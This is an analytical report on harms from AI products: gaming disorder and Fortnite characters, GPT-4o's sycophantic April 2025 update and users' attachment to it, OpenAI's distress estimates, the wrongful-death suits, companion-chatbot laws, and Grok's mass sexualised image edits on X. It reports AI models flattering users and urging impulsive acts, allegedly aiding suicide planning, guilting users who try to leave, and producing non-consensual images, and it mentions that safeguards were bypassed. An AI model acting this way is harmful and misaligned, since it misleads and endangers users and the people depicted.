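Safety now also depends on how island developers behave, because they write the characters' personalities. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbid them to create characters that act as romantic partners or give medical or mental-health guidance. The rules also forbid trying to bypass the safety systems. But a player can become attached to a character that nobody designed as a partner, as some users did to GPT-4o.

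### Heavy play and gaming disorder

Worden's condition also excludes addictive behaviour, which is harder to recognise than a slur. The World Health Organization includes gaming disorder in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, in effect since January 2022. A person with the disorder has impaired control over playing, increasingly puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's family, social, school or working life, or another important area. It normally has to last at least 12 months, but a clinician can diagnose the disorder sooner if the symptoms are severe and the other requirements are met.

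The definition doesn't include a number of hours. Consider two invented students, Maya and Tom, who both play for 35 hours a week.

| Criterion | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Cuts down to five hours a week before exams | Has tried three times to stop playing on weeknights and failed |
| Priority | Skips television to play, but still sees friends and goes to lectures | Has given up football and most of his lectures |
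| Consequences | Sleeps badly one weekend and goes to bed earlier the next | Lost his part-time job and now plays more |
| Impairment | Passes her exams | Has failed the year |
| Duration | Two years of heavy play | 14 months of these problems |

Only Tom meets the criteria. Maya has played heavily for longer, but she can stop when something else matters more. If Tom's problems had begun two months ago, a clinician would normally wait before making the diagnosis.

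Fortnite's servers would record the same 35 hours for both. The weekly reports that Epic Games offers parents also show how long a child has played, which can reveal heavy play but not whether the child has tried to stop. Finding that out requires asking the player or people who know the player well.

Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder vary widely. In *Global Prevalence of Gaming Disorder*, Stevens and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated that about 3 per cent of people have it, or about 2 per cent when they used only the studies with better sampling. Much of the variation between studies came from the choice of questionnaire. In *Internet Gaming Disorder*, Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) surveyed adults in four countries using a related American definition, and estimated that between 0.3 and 1 per cent might qualify for a diagnosis. For a game with a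 million players, these estimates imply between 3,000 and 30,000 people with the disorder. The true number could fall outside that range, since the surveys cover whole populations and a particular game may attract more or fewer people at risk.

Researchers also dispute whether gaming disorder should be a diagnosis. Aarseth and colleagues (2017) argued in an open letter about the World Health Organization's proposal that the research was poor, the criteria borrowed too much from those for drug use and gambling, and the label could stigmatise healthy players. Rumpf and colleagues (2018) replied in *Including Gaming Disorder in the ICD-11* that clinics already see people who need treatment, and that a recognised diagnosis helps these people get it.

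The main question is whether playing causes the trouble or mainly results from something else, such as depression. If Tom plays because he is depressed, he might only switch to another game if this one were duller. But a developer could still make his situation worse by designing a game that is harder to leave, so it needn't wait for the dispute to be settled before studying the effects of its design.

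### Does AI make games more addictive?

AI characters could make games harder to stop playing. Unlike a written story, AI Dungeon continues for as long as the player likes, and a character that remembers the player and always has something new to say may give them another reason to stay. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) argues that a system trained to hold people's attention can learn to influence them in ways that nobody designed, and that children are less able to resist. These mechanisms are plausible, but the framework doesn't measure how many players lose control of how much they play.

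Software can make people play more. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) describes a system at the games company Electronic Arts that adjusted difficulty to keep players in a game for as long as possible. The system increased engagement by up to 9 per cent. For someone who plays ten hours a week, a 9 per cent increase is another 54 minutes, too little to suggest addiction. But the same average increase could come from a large effect on a few people. It would result if 5 per cent of players, starting from average hours, began to play 2.8 times as long and nobody else changed.

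The evidence that generative characters or AI-tuned engagement cause gaming disorder is thin. It consists mostly of measurements of playing time and arguments about mechanisms. One player told Wired about writing more than a million words with AI Dungeon. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show impaired control.

A randomised trial could settle much of the question. In one game, a company would give some players generative characters and others scripted ones. Within each group, it would switch engagement tuning on for half the players and off for the rest, to separate the two effects. It would have to assign friends who play together to the same version, because they affect how long each other plays. The trial should last at least a year to match the usual diagnostic period. Clinicians who didn't know which version a player had would interview players at the start and end about their control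 over playing, its consequences and any impairment. The company would separately record hours played.

A simple comparison needs about 3,800 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in gaming disorder from 2 to 3 per cent. It needs more if friends are assigned together. That is a lot of interviews for a university but a small share of the players of a major online game. The company would need to let outside researchers publish the result whatever it was, and to agree in advance when it would withdraw a version that was harming people. Children would need their parents' consent and closer monitoring, but a trial that left them out couldn't show whether the effect is larger for them.

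## GPT-4o and the users who became attached to it

People can become attached to an AI model even if nobody has given it a character to play. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as a general-purpose model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. Most people used it for ordinary tasks, but some confided in it and came to think of it as a friend.

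OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o partly on whether users liked its replies. This works only if people tend to like the replies that are good for them. That condition depends on how users behave, and it publicly failed to hold in April 2025.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to determine which replies to encourage, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

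Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without any users. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but they also included questions about suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

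Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The metrics looked good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried the model liked it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting only a few days could affect many people.

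Blaming OpenAI for overruling the testers would be harsh, since "slightly off" could describe almost any change of tone and some testers were more worried about style. Not testing for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because the company already knew about the risk. It could have shown the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checked whether the praise changed. This simple test needs no users and could have run overnight.

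OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It also wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. If so, flattery had become more dangerous even before the update, because people were relying on the model for more important decisions.

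### How approval becomes flattery

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. If a user tells ChatGPT they are going to put their savings into a café, one reply might praise the idea and another might point out that rent would use up most of the revenue. The praise probably gets more thumbs-up because it is pleasant to read. The user rates the reply within seconds, but the café might take a year to fail, so the score reflects how the reply felt rather than how the advice turned out.

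Other reward signals can outweigh this, depending on how much each one counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

The candid reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. If the developer raises w from 0.3 to 0.4, the candid reply goes from leading by 0.02 to trailing by 0.04. The change is small, but training repeats the comparison over a huge number of replies and pushes the model in the same direction each time. A modest increase in w can therefore make a fairly candid model flatter its users, even if nobody at the company wants that and users do nothing unusual.

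The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model, and a model trained to win approval should do well on those measures. OpenAI could have learned more by asking users a month later whether the model's advice had turned out well.

In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the café, but it is less useful for someone who has replaced their friends with ChatGPT, because that person might be very satisfied for years.

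### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published a randomised trial of how talking to GPT-4o affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned participants to nine groups of about 109 people, each with a different combination of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). The table gives the results by type of chatbot and by time spent.

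| Measure | Scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | Not significant | Not significant | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

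The dependence scale measures distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The figures are adjusted for each person's earlier score, and those comparing voice with text are also adjusted for how long people talked.

The differences between voice and text are small, the largest being 0.11 on a five-point scale. Most participants weren't very dependent to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week. The voices sound more human than text, but were associated with slightly less dependence. This result is hard to interpret because it is adjusted for time spent talking, which the type of chatbot affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.35. Comparing people who talked for equally long therefore partly undoes the random assignment.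 The voices' advantages also faded among people who used them for longer.

People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across all the groups. Fang and colleagues point out that the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both declines.

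The result in the last column attracts the most concern. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers didn't assign people to long or short use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for a later break-up. Dependence could also cause heavy use instead of resulting from it.

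A trial could test this by limiting half its participants to five minutes a day and asking the others to talk for an hour. It would also need more of its participants to finish. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed its study. If people who disliked the chatbot's effect were more likely to leave, the results would look too favourable.

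The trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours every night, because even its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Phang and colleagues looked for such users by running automated classifiers over more than three million real conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed little or no sign of affection, support-seeking or other emotional use. Most of the classifiers found regular signs only in the top tenth of users. A few people showed these signs in more than half of their conversations, and an average over all users would hide almost anything that happened to them.

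### Benefits and newer trials

Some studies have found that people feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion, a chatbot such as Replika that is designed for a continuing emotional relationship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews this research, some of which is De Freitas's own. In experiments he published with colleagues in 2024, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, people felt better after each session, but the benefit didn't build up. The companion seemed to help mainly because people felt heard.

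In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people can be wrong about what helped them, but these reports are too serious to dismiss. They also mean that withdrawing a companion chatbot could do harm.

Newer trials have had mixed results. In a six-week trial, Cachia and colleagues (2026), including De Freitas, found that students given an AI companion designed to support well-being did better than students who weren't. Li and colleagues (2026) found that texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with word games and found no overall effect on loneliness or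 relationships. A follow-up four weeks after the trial ended found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

None of these trials supports the claim that chatting with an AI makes the typical person lonelier. But they are short, and a trial with 183 people would include few of the very heavy users who concern Phang and colleagues. The products also differ, and a companion built to improve students' well-being may be good for them even if a general assistant trained to please them is not.

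Longer studies have more worrying results, but the cause is hard to establish. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. However, the people who turn to a companion may be those already losing touch with their friends for some other reason.

### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress or attachment. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites a total of 800 million weekly users, which can be used to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

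| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding these up would count some people twice, because the same person can show more than one sign.

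The figures are also uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.05 per cent of users were planning suicide. A detector that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.11 per cent of everyone else would flag 0.15 per cent of users. The true number would then be 400,000 people, not 1.2 million, and nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be false alarms. A detector that missed most real cases could instead make the estimate too low.

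Even perfect figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In any population of 800 million, some people are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of them would tell a chatbot. People in distress may also be more likely to use one, particularly late at night when most others are asleep. Attachment to ChatGPT, unlike suicidal thoughts or psychosis, can't occur without ChatGPT. But OpenAI's count covers only potential signs of attachment, and it doesn't show how many of those people were worse off.

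OpenAI could learn more about causes from its own A/B tests. When it gives a new model to a random group of users, it could compare signs of distress in that group with those among users who still have the old one. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a good rule for an experiment designed to upset people. But OpenAI already tests new models on its users to see which they prefer, and counting signs of harm in the same tests wouldn't add any risk.

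A model's reply can ease or worsen a user's distress, whatever caused it. Clinicians compared replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42 per cent fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but the improvement is large enough to matter. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, by which time GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year.

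### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch presentation it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, presumably as a joke. Many users were already grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that a student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

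Lai analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o during the protest. In about 27 per cent, users expressed an attachment to the model, for example by calling it a companion, and in about 13 per cent they said their work depended on it. One person described the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". The posts show what the attachment was like, but they can't be used to estimate how common it was, because they came from only 381 accounts and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical.

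Many protesters also objected to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. A user who needed GPT-4o for work but had no attachment to it could reasonably make the same complaint. With enough notice, that user can test a replacement and adapt, but someone who regards the model as a friend may not accept any replacement.

OpenAI had some reason to expect trouble. In a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in November 2024, Phang and colleagues found that people were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and that heavy users reported slightly more distress about such changes. OpenAI couldn't have predicted the size of the protest from the survey, but the findings were a reason to give people time to prepare.

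The dispute continued after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. In September, Nick Turley, the company's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI did this for safety, because it had found that the newer models responded better. Someone who had gone to GPT-4o for comfort could feel abandoned when they were most upset.

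OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that it had given newer models more warmth and adjustable personalities. If the 0.1 per cent refers to all weekly users, it is about 800,000 people. If the total includes people without a paid subscription, who could not choose GPT-4o, the percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could. OpenAI says some business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

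The protesters often described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests this complaint by comparing several generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, does not attribute the difference to empathy. Attached users might still be right that something was missing. A new model can be as sympathetic as the old one but have different jokes, phrases and habits, and users may recognise their friend by those.

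The protest also made the product harder to fix. OpenAI had withdrawn a faulty version in about a day in April, but in August attached users persuaded it to restore a model it had meant to replace. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This didn't require any intent on GPT-4o's part. A developer that plans to withdraw a model if it proves harmful should therefore find out how users would react, and withdraw it gradually if a sudden loss could hurt them.

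### Attachment and addiction

*Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual and its American counterpart both recognise gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. The American manual lists gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Dependence on a chatbot has no diagnosis of its own.

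The #Keep4o posts are better evidence of attachment than of addiction. De Freitas identifies four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at being separated from them, turning to them for comfort, and feeling secure enough because of them to get on with life. Healthy relationships have all four. People cry when a friend moves abroad, so crying over the loss of GPT-4o doesn't establish addiction.

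Some users seem to be emotionally dependent on chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines conversations in which people repeatedly brought their worries and relationship problems to AI companions. One participant felt sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". That person was lonely, and the chatbot may have been a comfort, a substitute for looking for company, or both. Nothing in the remark suggests that they had tried to stop and failed.

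Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users have probably tried to stop using it and failed, like Tom in the gaming example. But protest posts and OpenAI's count of attached users don't record such attempts, so they can't show how many users this has happened to.

If users can't control how much they use a chatbot, the developer may help by setting time limits. If they can control it but have nobody else to talk to, a limit could leave them alone with their problems. De Freitas argues that the aim should be to prevent harmful attachment, not all attachment. That seems right, although a company that makes money from people's attention may not be the best judge of which attachments are harmful.

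### The wrongful-death suits

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself in April at 16. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and then confided in it, and that GPT-4o encouraged his dependence, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model to market. Seven more suits against the company followed in California in November, four of them over suicides.

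In its formal answer to the Raines, also in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use, which bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use".

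This defence resembles Tesla's argument that George McGee caused the Key Largo crash by ignoring the manual. Terms of use can require certain behaviour, but they don't ensure that people comply. A company that offers a free chatbot to anyone with a phone should expect some teenagers to use it without asking their parents, and some users to be suicidal. Both sides can also cite the 100 referrals. The safeguard worked in that the chatbot repeatedly gave the right advice, but the referrals would also have given OpenAI repeated signs that a user was in danger and wasn't taking that advice.

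Foreseeing that suicidal people will use a product is different from causing a particular death. The weekly estimates can't establish whether the chatbot caused Adam Raine's death or anyone else's. A court can examine what the chatbot said to him, what else was happening in his life and what OpenAI could have done, but may still find causation hard to determine.

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in general terms that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. Weak safeguards there matter most for attached users, who are likely to have the longest conversations.

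By February 2026 a court had combined several of the mental-health cases into a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would file more. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company will handle the cases with care and asks people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. It also says that adult users will soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. This requires the user to have chosen someone beforehand, but unlike a helpline referral, it doesn't rely on a person in crisis deciding to call.

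### Laws on companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may well apply to ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion. The law exempts characters in video games if they can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health.

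An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

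The law does more to address suicide and deception than dependence. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening and has stopped seeing friends won't see the three-hour reminder. The reminder also does little for someone who loves a chatbot while knowing that it isn't human.

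China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace users' social lives or induce dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The service would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ in detail.

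Requiring providers to assess dependence is much more ambitious than requiring a timer. A provider can't judge dependence from hours of use alone, so it would have to analyse people's private conversations, and its detector would have the same problem with false alarms as OpenAI's. A provider that intervened clumsily could also upset the people it was trying to help, as OpenAI did when it switched models during emotional conversations.

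The draft also said that companion services must let users leave easily and without obstruction. De Freitas and colleagues found five companion apps that responded to a goodbye with guilt or pressure. One chatbot told the user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such replies made people stay longer. A regulator can check for manipulative replies by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times and reading the responses, without judging whether any user is dependent.

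## Grok's image tool and misuse on a public network

Many of the people harmed by Grok's image tool, unlike GPT-4o's users, had not chosen to use the chatbot. They had only posted a photograph of themselves on X, formerly Twitter. Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owns X. In late 2025, any X user could reply to someone's photograph, mention Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly.

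Giving everyone this tool was safe only if users didn't ask for sexualised pictures of people who hadn't agreed to them. By the end of December, a great many users were asking for such pictures.

### From "Spicy Mode" to the January restrictions

In August 2025 xAI introduced "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests on X to undress people in photographs escalated throughout December. On 28 December Grok's account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. Users can prompt a chatbot to apologise, so the post wasn't necessarily a statement by xAI.

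*Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, in The Independent, reports that X gave users a new feature for altering real photographs on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days that began with it. Musk's post probably drew people to the tool, but it came so soon after the new feature that these totals don't show how much of the increase each caused.

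French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January, and the Paris prosecutor widened an existing inquiry into X. On 5 January, one woman wrote about a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* quoted a European Commission spokesman on the spicy mode: "This is not spicy. This is illegal."

X restricted image-making by Grok's account to paying subscribers on 8 January, or 9 January according to European reports. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for verification, made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78 per cent, but anyone who paid could still make the same pictures.

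On 14 January X announced that nobody would be able to use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics reported that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had already fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January, so X had probably begun filtering before the announcement.

Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the non-profit research group CIR, reports that on 9 January the group's staff needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child abuse images.

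The problem continued long after January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that in June Grok was still hosting deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI). In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*).

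### Estimates of the number of images

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) gives the most widely quoted estimate, three million sexualised images in 11 days. Two other groups sampled Grok's images over slightly different periods.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%; 81% of these people were women |
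| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million over 11 days |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. With a sample this large, chance variation would change the estimated total of sexualised images by only about 30,000 either way, so the tool's mistakes matter more. El Español's *Grok habría generado 3 millones de fotos sexualizadas de mujeres* (2026) gives the tool's accuracy as 95 per cent. If the tool misjudged one image in 20, and every mistake went in the same direction, the true total would be between 2.8 and 3.2 million.

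The definition is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual poses or in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothing. It didn't see the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't tell whether Grok had altered a real photograph, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the person had agreed. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would fit the definition. The figure of three million is therefore not a count of victims, or even of images made without consent.

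Still, the estimates are consistent. The Center's total includes almost two million images of women, according to The Independent, close to the Times's 1.8 million. This agreement is useful because the Center and Musk are opponents. He sued it in 2023 over how it had collected data from X, and a court dismissed the case.

The AI Forensics figures also suggest that the surge changed the number of requests more than their nature. About 43 per cent of its sample showed women in minimal attire (81 per cent of 53 per cent), close to the Times's 41 per cent for the following week. The definitions differ and the periods overlap by a day, so this is only a rough comparison. But most of AI Forensics' sampling period came before Musk's post, and sexualised images were already common in that period.

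The Center used software to find possible sexualised images of children in its sample, and people who checked them confirmed 101. Scaling up from the sample gives a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone means the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and it would be higher if the software missed some images. AI Forensics found people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2 per cent of its images, four times the Center's rate. However, AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to judge ages, and its count included people who were fully dressed (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

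X and xAI did not respond to the Times's request for comment. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Even so, 29 per cent of the images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. The Center's count included children in swimwear, so it doesn't contradict him. But on 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that identifies child abuse material, had reported finding criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13, allegedly made with Grok, on the dark web (Bloomberg Law, *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The Foundation had found nothing as clearly illegal from Grok on X.

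### The same capability in private and in public

Grok's app and website could produce far more explicit images than its account on X, according to Wired reporting cited by AI Forensics. The model's capability therefore doesn't explain the outcry over the public tool. The setting on X added to the harm.

Grok posted its images where the people they showed could see them. AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post. A woman could open the replies to her own photograph and find a sexualised version there, where her friends, colleagues and family could see it too. Someone who makes the same picture with a private app has to take an extra step to send it to her or post it.

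Making these images with Grok also took almost no effort. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines the message board 4chan, where some users request sexualised images of real people and have to wait for someone with the right software to agree to make them. On X, Grok made the images itself, and it was free to use until 8 January. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the totals aren't directly comparable because videos take more work than still images.

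Because requests and results were public, people could copy them. CIR collected 1,625 abusive requests in one hour on 7 January and found similar or repeated wording in more than half. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed a sample of roughly 500 posts and found that users were also coaching one another on how to ask, The Guardian reported.

A simple model shows how much imitation can matter. Suppose that each abusive image on display leads viewers to make another r images on average. Those images lead to r² more, and so on. For r below 1, the total from one original image is

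1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If nobody else sees the original, r is zero and the total is one. The total rises to two if r is 0.5 and to ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last until people lose interest or the company intervenes.

Under the model, an imperfect filter can also prevent a larger share of images on a public network than in a private tool. A filter that blocks half of all requests would prevent half the images in a private tool. On a public network where r was 0.9, it would halve the number of original images and cut r to 0.45. The expected total from each original request would fall from ten to 0.5 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.9, a reduction of 91 per cent. This assumes that people whose requests are blocked don't try again. Many would, and a workaround posted on X could spread as the images do.

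Nobody has published an estimate of r for Grok, and repeated wording doesn't prove imitation. One person may have sent the same request many times, or people may have thought of the same short phrase independently. CIR also searched by keyword, which favours similar requests. X could test for imitation by using its own records to check whether people who saw such a request were more likely to go on to make one than similar people who hadn't seen one.

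The private tools may also have produced a great many images. CIR notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have stronger safeguards, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". However, outsiders can't count images that people make in private and never post. The evidence is strong that publishing the results added humiliation and made copying easy, but it can't show that people made more images on X than they would have with an equally permissive private app.

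### What X and xAI could have foreseen

People had been using AI to undress others in images for years before Grok's surge. Apps that did this were available in mainstream app stores from 2023. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself, and one post drew more than 47 million views before it disappeared. The 4chan study found that targets there have shifted from celebrities towards ordinary people, whose images attract less public attention.

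X and xAI also had a warning about Grok in particular. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would edit photos of women to remove their clothes, in public on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies used to make such images, cites the article. The companies had seven months to deal with the problem before they made image editing easier.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to regularly assess the risks of its service. AI Forensics found that X had named generative AI as a significant source of risk in these assessments. But according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X left Grok out of all three of its annual reports. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or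 three people for most of 2025.

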